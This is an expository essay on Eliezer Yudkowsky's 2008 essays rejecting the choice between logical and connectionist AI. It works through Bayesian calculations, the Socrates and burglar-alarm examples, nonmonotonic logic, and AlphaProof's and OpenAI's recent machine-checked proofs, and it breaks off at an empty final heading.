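# Yudkowsky's 2008 rejection of the choice between logical and connectionist AI

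## The choice between logic and neural networks, and why the essays refused it

In November and December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published several essays on how to design AI. One of them, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", starts with people outside the field, who often asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems when they heard what he worked on. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, which its programmers have usually collected from human specialists. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training on examples sets the weights. Yudkowsky declined to choose because he thought the question was a product of good marketing, and that anyone who accepted it was already mistaken about what the options were.

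### Symbolic AI and connectionism

Symbolic AI, also known as logical AI or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), uses programs that manipulate explicit statements by rules of logic. A programmer types in "Socrates is a human" and "all humans are mortal", and the program derives "Socrates is mortal". Dreyfus (1991), in *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*, traced the hope behind such programs to the early philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein held that the world consists of facts, that analysis can break facts down into primitive objects, and that people picture those facts to themselves. On that view, a programmer who found the primitive elements and the logical relations between them would have most of what a mind needs.

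Connectionism builds AI from networks of simple connected units that learn the strengths of their connections. Programmers don't type in facts such as "Socrates is a human." Researchers were building such networks in the 1950s, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, credits the name to a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. He was already writing about "ideological foes" of connectionism who were keen to wipe it out in one go.

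Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described the two camps as working in opposite directions in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). Symbolic researchers mostly worked from the top down. They started from common-sense psychology, imagined a process that could play some game or solve some puzzle, and kept breaking it into parts until a computer could run them. Connectionists worked from the bottom up. They started with something like a simplified brain cell and looked for ways to wire many of them together. In the 1960s the top-down programs improved so quickly that networks fell behind, and networks also needed more memory and computation than anyone then had.

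By 1990 each camp could point to the other's failures. Engineers could build robots that competed with skilled workers at assembling machinery, but no robot could help with ordinary housework. Minsky argued that this was because a household lacks the constraints of a factory, and a rule that looks general in a small domain picks up exceptions as soon as the domain widens. Networks did well at recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but badly at parsing sentences, reasoning towards a goal and working out causes. He blamed both communities for the rift. The symbolic researchers had cared too much about logical consistency and built systems too rigid to handle exceptions. The connectionists had tried to build learning systems with as little built-in structure as possible, as if a neutral design could serve every purpose. But even a design that looks neutral contains assumptions about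 which things count as similar.

Minsky called the question of which approach to pursue "simply a wrong question". His list of about a dozen ways to represent knowledge in a machine includes both neural networks and predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic.

Minsky, a famous insider, had already refused the choice in 1990, eighteen years before Yudkowsky, but the two differed on what should follow. Minsky wanted systems that combine many kinds of representation. He thought that hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" brings to mind a picture of the scene, a script for how giving usually goes, assumptions about people's motives, and more, and that a machine would need the same variety and some way to manage it. He also thought that both camps were wrong to try to explain intelligence from as few assumptions as possible, as physicists explain matter, and that biology was a better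 guide.

Yudkowsky has little patience with hybrids, and he pities people who strain to think outside the two camps and then propose combining them. He also believes that probability theory, a compact body of mathematics, provides a standard for judging any reasoner. Minsky would probably have seen this as the physics ideal again. Yudkowsky could reply that a standard for good reasoning doesn't determine how a mind must be built, so a mind with a thousand different parts could still meet the standard or fall short of it. Their disagreement is still real, but it isn't about logic versus neural networks.

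### Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for AI, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was concerned with what would happen if somebody built a machine more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky himself worked on how to build such a machine so that the outcome is good, which he called Friendly AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2014), in *Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy*, an unsympathetic piece about the institute's outlook, calls him its "philosopher-in-chief".

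Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about the ways human judgment goes wrong. In late 2008 they argued there about how suddenly a self-improving AI might pull ahead of everyone else, and they later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's essays on AI design appeared in the same weeks, and at least one reader took them as preparation for the debate, which helps explain some of their polemical tone. They are blog posts, written several a week for a mostly non-specialist audience.

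The LessWrong wiki's *On Designing AI (Sequence)* begins with two essays about randomness, "Lawful Uncertainty" and "Worse than Random". (LessWrong is the forum that later took over Yudkowsky's posts from the blog.) Next are "Selling Nonapples", on the mistake of treating the rejection of one plan as a plan, and "The Nature of Logic". "Logical or Connectionist AI?" appeared on 17 November 2008, as MinibearRex (2012) confirms in *Seq Rerun Logical or Connectionist AI*. "Failure by Analogy" and "Failure by Affective Analogy" came out within about a day of it, and the list ends with "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence".

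By 2008, Yudkowsky had rejected both logical and connectionist AI for at least ten years. In a September mailing-list post, *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he answered a correspondent who expected memory, imagination and intuition to emerge from artificial neural networks. He defined classical AI as the idea that all computers work by manipulating meaningful tokens under the rules of abstract thought. Connectionism, as he defined it, was the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that a neural net has to catch it. "Both paradigms are flat wrong", he wrote, adding that people had fought this battle many times and he did not mean to fight it again.

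In 1998, Yudkowsky's alternative to both was the hard work of programming thought by hand. He said a programmer could reduce analogy, for example, to simpler elements, as Douglas Hofstadter's program Copycat had done. The AI he had in mind would use logical routines for arithmetic or chess, much as a person uses a pocket calculator, but would not be made of them. He mentioned probability only once, in passing. By 2008, he still rejected the choice between logic and neural networks, but the rest of his position had changed. Probability had become central, and instead of calling for thought to be programmed by hand, he demanded that the builder understand what the program is doing.

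### Three claims

The essays contain three separate claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky argues that logical AI and neural networks are two designs among many, so the failure of one is no argument for the other. He writes that "the grand dichotomy is a lie". His main counterexample is Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. He could not place them on a line from logic to neural networks.

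The *probability claim* is that reasoning works to the extent that it does what probability theory prescribes, whatever the machinery. Yudkowsky makes this claim in "The Nature of Logic", where he describes how programmers struggled to make logical databases withdraw conclusions when given new facts, and how Bayesian networks then handled such cases with a method "provably correct as probability theory". The essay demonstrates the claim only for problems in which an effect has several possible causes, a much narrower range than the claim covers.

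The *understanding claim* is that builders should not expect to get general intelligence, or a good outcome from it, without understanding how intelligence works. General intelligence here means competence across the whole range of problems that people can handle. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", an acquaintance praises neural networks because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky considers that lack of understanding a defect.

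"Logical or Connectionist AI?" argues mostly for the framing claim. The other two claims appear in asides. In one, Yudkowsky admires a running robot controlled by a network of about twenty neurons and stresses that its builders knew how the network worked. He also says he expects GOFAI never to produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon, but he attributes this to his own view of intelligence, which he doesn't defend there. He isn't neutral about neural networks either, telling a commenter, "I'm no fan of neurons". A reader could think he was wrong about neural networks and still accept everything the essay establishes about the choice.

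### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

Yudkowsky begins with how neural networks were promoted. By his account, their promoters had a respectable mathematical method, which computes how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts every weight to reduce it. He complains that they "left out the math" and presented networks as a revolt against Spock, the coldly logical officer in *Star Trek*. They described logic as rigid, centralised and controlling, and networks as flexible, decentralised and free. They argued, roughly, that the failure of logical systems to produce real AI showed that intelligence isn't logical, so researchers needed something bottom-up, like neural networks.

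He then shows that the same pitch works for anything. His template has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All previous attempts at AI have failed to produce real intelligence.
2. All previous attempts lacked delicious lemon glazing.
3. Therefore an AI with delicious lemon glazing will work.

Both premises are true. No earlier program had succeeded, and none had glazing. But the second premise is true of every untried idea, so the same argument supports chocolate sprinkles and carbon transistors equally well, and gives no reason to pick one over another. Yudkowsky uses the transistor example himself. Every failed program ran on silicon, so by the same logic silicon caused the failures.

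Nobody would fall for the glazing version of the argument, but Yudkowsky argues that people fell for the neural network version because its promoters added an unstated premise, that logic and neural networks are the only two possibilities. With that premise, the argument is valid: either A or B, not A, therefore B. Every failure of one approach then counts as evidence for the other. Without the premise, the argument is only "technique 283 has failed, so adopt technique 420", and the natural response is to ask about technique 59,832.

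Yudkowsky also argues that a system's failure doesn't show which part was at fault. A computer stops working if someone pulls out its power cord, but that doesn't mean a good computer shouldn't have a processor or a fan. In the same way, a thousand failed logical programs might all have lacked the same thing, and a successful AI might still contain a good deal of logic.

### The argument in numbers

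Since Yudkowsky wants people to judge reasoning by probability theory, it seems fair to put his own argument through it. The tool is Bayes' rule, the formula that turns a prior probability (how likely a hypothesis was before the evidence) and a likelihood (how strongly the hypothesis led one to expect the evidence) into an updated, or posterior, probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given". P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the results.

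Suppose exactly one route leads to general intelligence, and someone starts with illustrative probabilities of 0.3 for logic, 0.1 for neural networks and 0.6 for something else, including mixtures. They then see evidence that would have probability 0 if logic were the right route and 1 otherwise. The overall probability of that evidence is 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so neural networks rise from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14, and "something else" rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. The other options split logic's 0.3 in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so most of it goes to options that nobody was promoting.

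Without the third option, the same three-to-one ratio gives logic a starting probability of 0.75 and neural networks 0.25, and ruling out logic raises neural networks to 1. The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the difference between 0.14 and 1 comes entirely from assuming there were only two candidates, which illustrates the framing claim.

Decades of failure did not rule logic out. A more realistic assumption is that such a long record of failure had an even chance of happening if logic was the right route, and was certain otherwise. The probability for logic then falls from 0.30 to about 0.18, and the probability for neural networks rises slightly to 0.12. Even that increase is too generous because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. If their record is also given a likelihood of one half, their probability ends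 up lower than it started.

| | Logic | Neural networks | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Logic ruled out | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Logic ruled out, only two options allowed | 0 | 1 | – |
| Logic's failures count against it, but not decisively | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Both camps' failures count, but not decisively | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

This mostly supports Yudkowsky, but he overstates his case in one place. He writes that his low opinion of GOFAI does not follow "even as suggestive evidence" from the fact that a thousand systems written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, had not yielded general intelligence. By Bayes' rule, that isn't quite right. If failure was even slightly less likely when logic was the right route than when it wasn't, then failure lowers the probability of logic and raises the total probability of the alternatives.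 Neural networks get some of that increase, as in the small rise from 0.10 to 0.14, unless their own record cancels it.

How much the failure of logical AI counts against it depends on how soon one expected success. Someone who thought that even the right approach had only a 5% chance of succeeding by 2008 would have expected failure either way, so the failure would lower their probability that logic was the right approach only from 0.30 to about 0.29. Yudkowsky was close to that position, since he thought that mathematical progress takes far longer than it looks in hindsight. A thousand programs that all share one flaw are also much weaker evidence than a thousand independent tests. Yudkowsky should therefore have called the evidence weak.

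### Was the division real?

The sharpest reply to the essay came from a commenter who accepted Yudkowsky's historical and technical details but thought he had missed something. For many people in the 1980s, the commenter wrote, "neural networks" was shorthand for a whole style of computing based on continuous quantities rather than logic's discrete symbols. The symbolic camp also covered a range of approaches. By the 1970s its researchers knew that ordinary logic wasn't enough and were exploring many alternatives, including logics that allowed conclusions to be withdrawn. The familiar division was therefore better understood as a boundary between two large regions of possible designs. The communities were also separate, and AI researchers of the time did not learn or use continuous mathematics or want to see it in their papers.

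This objection is stronger than it may look, because every design either relies on continuous quantities or doesn't. If all the discrete designs had failed, the answer would have to be a continuous one, and the either/or argument would hold after all.

The argument would work for continuous methods as a whole, but the promoters were selling only neural networks. If the 0.6 for "something else" is split into 0.4 for other continuous methods and 0.2 for other discrete ones, ruling out everything discrete removes 0.5 in total and raises neural networks from 0.1 to 0.2. That is better than the 0.14 above, but the other continuous methods now stand at 0.8. They include Bayesian networks, which compute with probabilities, and much of ordinary statistics. The commenter has shown that a researcher in 1985 had some reason to abandon discrete methods, but the failures of logic don't show which continuous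 method to choose instead. Nor had anyone ruled out all discrete methods. Researchers had tried many logics, though not all of them, and those failures are stronger evidence than the failure of a single design would be.

The commenter seems to me right about the history, and the essay is weaker for leaving it out. Yudkowsky treats the opposition as a publicity trick. Minsky, who watched it happen, described two research communities kept apart by their habits of mind. Another commenter on the essay added that after AI researchers had promised too much and lost their funding, they needed a new label to set themselves apart from earlier attempts. A division can be real in who reads whose papers and who gets the grants, and it can have practical effects. The first commenter suspected that it helped to explain why seventeen years passed between the first trainable network and a method for training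 deeper ones. But this doesn't make the division a sound premise in an argument about what will work.

Jed Harris, another commenter, thought that Yudkowsky's reactions were fair but that the research community had outgrown most of the dispute some time before 2008. Neural networks had stood in for statistical learning in general until serious researchers took it up under its own name. This narrows the essay's target more than it weakens its argument. Yudkowsky did say that the question came from people who don't work in AI, though he blamed researchers for teaching it to them. Specialists haven't entirely dropped the topic either. *Looking Back, Looking Ahead*, a later column on the symbolic and connectionist traditions, still treats the debate as ongoing and points out that there is much more to intelligence than either view.

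## The Socrates database: what formal logic can and cannot do

A day before he refused to choose between logic and neural networks, Yudkowsky had explained in "The Nature of Logic" what he thought logic was good for. His example is the Socrates program, about the smallest logical AI anyone could write. Its programmer enters two statements in first-order logic, a notation with symbols for objects, for their properties and relations, and for generalisations over all of them:

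- human(Socrates)
- for every x, if human(x) then mortal(x)

The program puts "Socrates" in place of x, finds that the first statement satisfies the "if", and prints mortal(Socrates). AI researchers spent years building much bigger versions of this. When those programs failed, some people blamed reason itself. Yudkowsky thought these people had overestimated how much reasoning the programs were doing.

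### What people did outside the program

In Yudkowsky's story, Socrates is about to drink hemlock and somebody uses the database to save him. People do most of the work before anyone types anything. Someone has to pick out Socrates as a stable object from raw sensation, notice that many such objects are alike in wearing clothes and talking, draw a boundary around the cluster, call it "human", and learn that hemlock kills its members. An operator then looks at Socrates, judges from his shape and clothes that he belongs in the cluster, and types that in.

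After the program prints its one line, a person still has to connect the symbol on the screen with the man holding the cup, decide they want him to live, think of a way to stop him, and knock the cup out of his hand.

So the program made a single inference, and it didn't have to choose which one, because in the story its only fact about humans is that they are mortal. With a million facts about humans, it could just as well have derived that Socrates has a liver, since logic doesn't determine that mortality is the urgent question about a man with a cup of poison. Yudkowsky therefore credits the program with "a quantum of cognitive labor", and then reduces even that credit because the program only confirmed that the inference was valid.

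The program derives one consequence of what its users already believed, which is trivial with two statements but can be very valuable with a hundred million. A sceptic could object that the program adds nothing. If "mortal" is part of the definition of "human", nobody can know that Socrates is human until he has died, and the conclusion only repeats the premise. One commenter on the essay had learned as a student in the 1980s that syllogisms add nothing to knowledge. Yudkowsky found this too severe. The operator classified Socrates by his shape and clothes, and people had learned about hemlock from other cases, so combining the two predicts something about Socrates that nobody has yet observed.

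Another commenter doubted that people have to work out the category "human", since the brain may recognise other people by instinct. That could well be true, but it would mean that evolution worked out the category, which the program still hasn't done.

### Why a million steps can be safe

Logic is useful because it preserves truth. From the premises "all green objects are round" and "all round objects are soft", a program can derive "all green objects are soft" by rearranging sentences, without examining any objects. In logic, a "model" is a particular collection of objects with settled facts about which object has which property. In every model where both premises are true, the conclusion is also true. The rules never lead from true statements to a false one, however many steps the program takes, but they don't make any statement true.

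Yudkowsky's example of a good use for formal logic is verifying a computer chip with a hundred million transistors. Its makers don't want to recall it over a multiplication bug, but they can't test every case. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs (about 3.4 × 10^38), and a machine that tested a billion billion pairs a second would need about eleven trillion years. Instead, the engineers describe the transistors in logic (if this one is 0 now, that one will be 1 at the next tick) and prove that the circuit multiplies correctly for all pairs. The proof applies to the physical chip because a transistor is very nearly always either on or off.

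Everyday categories are less crisp. A detector may report "green" for a borderline object on one occasion and "not green" on the next, and most generalisations about people have exceptions. Yudkowsky asks what happens to a long derivation if its premises hold only 999 times in 1,000. If the errors are independent and each step brings in one such premise, the chance that all n premises hold is 0.999^n:

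| Steps | Chance that every premise holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10^435 |

To keep 99% confidence over a million steps, each premise could fail only about once in a hundred million times.

Confidence falls steeply when each step adds an independent chance of error, as when somebody applies a rule with rare exceptions to a thousand different people. If a thousand steps all rest on the same doubtful premise, confidence stays at 99.9%. A conclusion can also be true by luck even if a premise is false. But people reasoning about the everyday world keep bringing in new, slightly unreliable facts, so Yudkowsky's warning still applies to most of what they think about.

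One reader asked whether a logical database is just a probabilistic one in which every probability is 100%. For simple if-then steps, that is about right. In probability theory, P(B) is at least P(A) × P(B | A). If both factors are 1, B is certain, which is the Socrates inference. If both are 0.999, P(B) is only guaranteed to be at least about 0.998, and the loss grows with every further step. First-order logic does not record that loss. It also lets later steps use a proved statement without tracking how it was proved, which is convenient in mathematics but causes problems when new evidence undermines a premise.

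### Choosing the next step

The first of Yudkowsky's two technical conclusions was that logic is better at verifying arguments than at constructing them, because its rules determine which steps are allowed but not which are useful. If only ten steps were allowed at each point, a twenty-step proof would be one of 10^20 possible sequences, and real proofs usually allow far more than ten.

Yudkowsky also thought the programs of 2008 were still poor at guiding their own inference. Proving a chip correct required a person to suggest lemmas, the intermediate statements that a proof establishes on the way to its goal. He didn't think this had to last. He thought mathematics might well apply to choosing what to infer next, but it would not be the mathematics of logic.

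Yudkowsky was right about the programs of the time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites two successes of machine-checked proof, the four-colour theorem about maps and a verified compiler called CompCert, and notes that such projects typically took extensive expert work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) says that writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

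### AlphaProof

Hubert and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaProof, which takes over much of this work. It combines a neural network with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In Lean, a user states a theorem formally and then applies tactics, which are small programs that change what is left to prove. One tactic might split a goal into two parts, and another might apply a known theorem. The tactics build a complete record of the argument. A core program called the kernel checks that record, doing the same job as the Socrates database on a far larger scale.

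The network has three billion weights and chooses which steps to try. It takes in the current state of the proof, meaning the hypotheses and the remaining goals, and outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how long the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, gets new states back, and concentrates on the branches that look shortest. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score. When a goal splits into several parts, only the longest part counts towards the score, which rewards the system for dividing a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

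DeepMind first trained the network to predict the next piece of text in a large body of code and mathematics, then trained it on about 300,000 examples of tactics from proofs written by people. Next, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof learned by trial and error as it tried to prove or disprove these statements, using Lean's proof checks as feedback. Many of the translations could be wrong without harming the training, since the system could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

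The network learned a lot from this training about which steps are worth trying. By the end, the system solved about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before it returns to the original. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past IMO problems other than geometry and on problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. They measured computation in time on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip:

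| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the past IMO problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

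DeepMind then tested AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO. It proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

People still did some of the work that Yudkowsky had placed outside the program. Human experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand, and the contest's organisers had already decided which questions were worth asking. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model guessed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Hubert and colleagues concede that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians have to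 invent new ones. But Engineer News (2026), a secondary source, reports that a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, has moved into research, solving nine open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection and proving 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

AlphaProof is also an exception to Yudkowsky's demand that builders understand what their program is doing. Its builders know how Lean's kernel works and how they trained the network, but they did not write the rules by which it chooses tactics. They can still trust the finished proofs because the kernel rejects every invalid step. The exception depends on having a reliable checker, which exists for formal mathematics but not for a decision about whether to knock a cup out of someone's hand.

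### The proofs of 2025 and 2026

Within a year of AlphaProof's silver medal, a language model did better without a proof checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its experimental model solved five of six IMO problems in July 2025 and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without outside tools, and three former IMO winners graded them. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said problems at this level were too hard for AI to solve in real time. He pointed out that nobody could hire enough people to grade the long proofs that training would produce.

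Grading became the bottleneck once models moved on to research problems. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten of them, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of answers to such problems is hard to establish without expert review. For a later set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean.

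Then, on 8 September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said it took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Scientific American wrote that day that certification in Lean all but guaranteed the proof was correct.

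That was true of the Lean proof, but not necessarily of the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that they don't match. In Lemma 8.6, for instance, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the one Lean checked. The Lean code also often puts stricter conditions on how fast certain functions may change, so its lemmas cover fewer cases and don't prove the written versions.

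According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, which OpenAI has confirmed. The discrepancy is probably not fatal. Hansen told the Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, just not the one in the paper, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. Still, this is the same problem the operator had in the Socrates story. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from what somebody typed, but not that the typed symbols mean what readers think they mean. Mistranslations did no harm in AlphaProof's training, but they matter a great deal here.

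On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which form 372 groups of related results and came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company estimated that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and promised to add more Lean proofs over time. About 42% of the main results have a machine-checked Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

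The first corrections came within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Long derivations have this weakness because one false step invalidates everything that depends on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

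Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs without a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view and his complaint that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve.

A Lean proof also can't show whether a result is new or worth having. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Yudkowsky had listed "deciding which theorems are important" as a separate problem from checking them. Machines may be starting to do that too. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the October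 problems itself, because they couldn't imagine anyone at OpenAI thinking of such specific questions. Infobae adds that OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about it.

Outsiders still cannot check some other claims. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

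Yudkowsky's division of labour has held up well. Logic still verifies the proof, and something else has to find it and connect its symbols to what people mean. His remark about lemmas is now out of date, as he acknowledged it might be, because trained networks propose the intermediate steps and often the whole argument.

### The hybrids he mocked

AlphaProof combines a logical part with a neural network, making it the kind of hybrid Yudkowsky mocked in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" He joked that compromise may sound wise without being the best design.

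His defenders can reply that he was mocking a motive for building hybrids. Someone who combines the two camps' systems just because they think both must be partly right has no more of an argument than the promoter of lemon glazing. They haven't explained what each part would do or why the combination should work. AlphaProof's designers could explain both. Lean can't choose proof steps, so a network proposes them and Lean catches its mistakes. The reply also fits the calculator-like role that Yudkowsky gave to logical routines in 1998.

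This reply saves his argument but is too generous to the essay, in which Yudkowsky neither distinguished good hybrids from bad ones nor gave an example of one worth trying. Yet only the day before, he had written that logic could verify a proof but couldn't guide the search for one. A reader of both essays could have thought of combining logic with something that guides the search, but the second essay would have discouraged them from looking for it.

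A later commenter on that essay suggested combining a neural network with an expert system that would guide its learning. AlphaProof partly works that way, since its network learns from the results of Lean's proof checks, although the network guides the search during a proof.

People still disagree about how much hybrids matter. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of purely neural AI, argues that modern models increasingly depend on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. OpenAI's gold-medal model found its proofs without such tools, which is evidence against him. But three people could grade that model's answers, and they would have a much harder time with 722 research manuscripts. At that volume, mathematicians probably need logic to check which proofs are right, even if networks can find proofs without it.

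## The burglar alarm: reasoning with probability and causes

Logical reasoning stays reliable over a million steps because it never requires withdrawing a conclusion. The other main example in "The Nature of Logic" is a situation in which people routinely do so. A burglar alarm goes off, so the householder concludes that there is a burglar. Then she hears there was an earthquake that day. Earthquakes also set off alarms, so she attributes the alarm to the earthquake and stops believing there was a burglar. But if she had learned of the burglar from the police instead of the alarm, the earthquake would be no reason to change her mind.

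People find this easy, but it was hard to program because the right response to the earthquake depends on why the householder believed there was a burglar, and first-order logic does not record the reasons for a belief.

### Rules that take back conclusions

Suppose a programmer gives a logical database three rules:

- if the alarm rings, there is a burglar
- if there is an earthquake, the alarm rings
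- if there is an earthquake and the alarm rings, there is no burglar

Yudkowsky returned to the puzzle in *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012) and called these rules a logical contradiction. A reader pointed out that the rules can all be true, but only if earthquakes never happen. An earthquake would imply both a burglar and no burglar, so the program proves that there are no earthquakes. The contradiction arises when someone enters that an earthquake happened, and ordinary logic then allows the program to derive any statement.

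Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove any. In the early 1980s AI researchers proposed several nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists Ray Reiter's default logic among them. Bochman (2023) restates Reiter's definition of a default theory as a set of ordinary axioms plus a set of default rules. A default rule for the alarm might allow the conclusion that there is a burglar if the alarm is ringing and everything else believed is consistent with there having been no earthquake.

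"Everything else believed" includes conclusions the program hasn't drawn yet, so the program has to find a whole set of beliefs that fits the rules that produced it. There may be several such sets. In a standard example, Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic allows one set of beliefs in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't.

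Default logic, a kind of nonmonotonic logic, can solve the burglar alarm puzzle as Yudkowsky tells it. The earthquake blocks only the rule for inferring a burglar from the alarm, so the programmer can add a separate rule for inferring a burglar from a police report. This approach ran into trouble when programmers needed exceptions for everything.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained why exceptions were the wrong tool. In *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, Pearl (1987) imagined a program with the rule that if a boy called Joe can read, he is probably over seven. If the program learns that Joe recites Shakespeare, it should conclude that he can read and is therefore probably over seven. If it learns that Joe's father is a professor of English, it should again expect that Joe can read. But although this fact has the same logical form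 as the first, it is no reason to think Joe is older. If anything, the father's job partly explains why Joe can read.

The programmer could add "unless his father is an English professor" to the rule. But then every rule would need an unmanageable list of exceptions, and this exception would also block good conclusions. If a test shows that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, he is probably over seven, whatever his father does.

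Pearl's remedy was to label each rule as causal, going from cause to effect (fire causes smoke), or evidential, going from effect to cause (smoke suggests fire). A belief that rests only on a causal rule is an expectation, and he didn't let expectations trigger evidential rules. Without that restriction, a program that expected an alarm after news of an earthquake would conclude that there was a burglar. The first heading in the journal version, *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (Pearl, 1988), is the general principle that how someone came to hold a belief determines what they should infer from it.

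Labels alone weren't enough, because causes differ in strength. When a car won't start, finding that the spark plugs have been removed makes it unnecessary to suspect the battery, but finding that they are merely old does not. Pearl thought a rough scale of strengths might be enough for many purposes, but he recommended Bayesian analysis as the standard for checking such systems.

Nonmonotonic logic also had trouble with time. In Hanks and McDermott (1986), *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The default is that facts stay as they are. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. But the logics equally allow an outcome in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, because each outcome breaks the default once. Hanks and McDermott concluded that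 the logics they had examined were inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning.

Yudkowsky dismisses nonmonotonic logic as messy and ad hoc. That was a reasonable verdict on the logics of 1986, but researchers, including Pearl himself, kept developing the field. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, combined if-then rules of varying firmness with the ability to retract beliefs. Bochman still counted default logic among the field's key formalisms in 2023. Bochman (2024), in *Causal reasoning from almost first principles*, then derived a single theory that covers both Pearl's approach to causes and several nonmonotonic logics, so the two traditions are closer than Yudkowsky's account suggests.

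### The network in numbers

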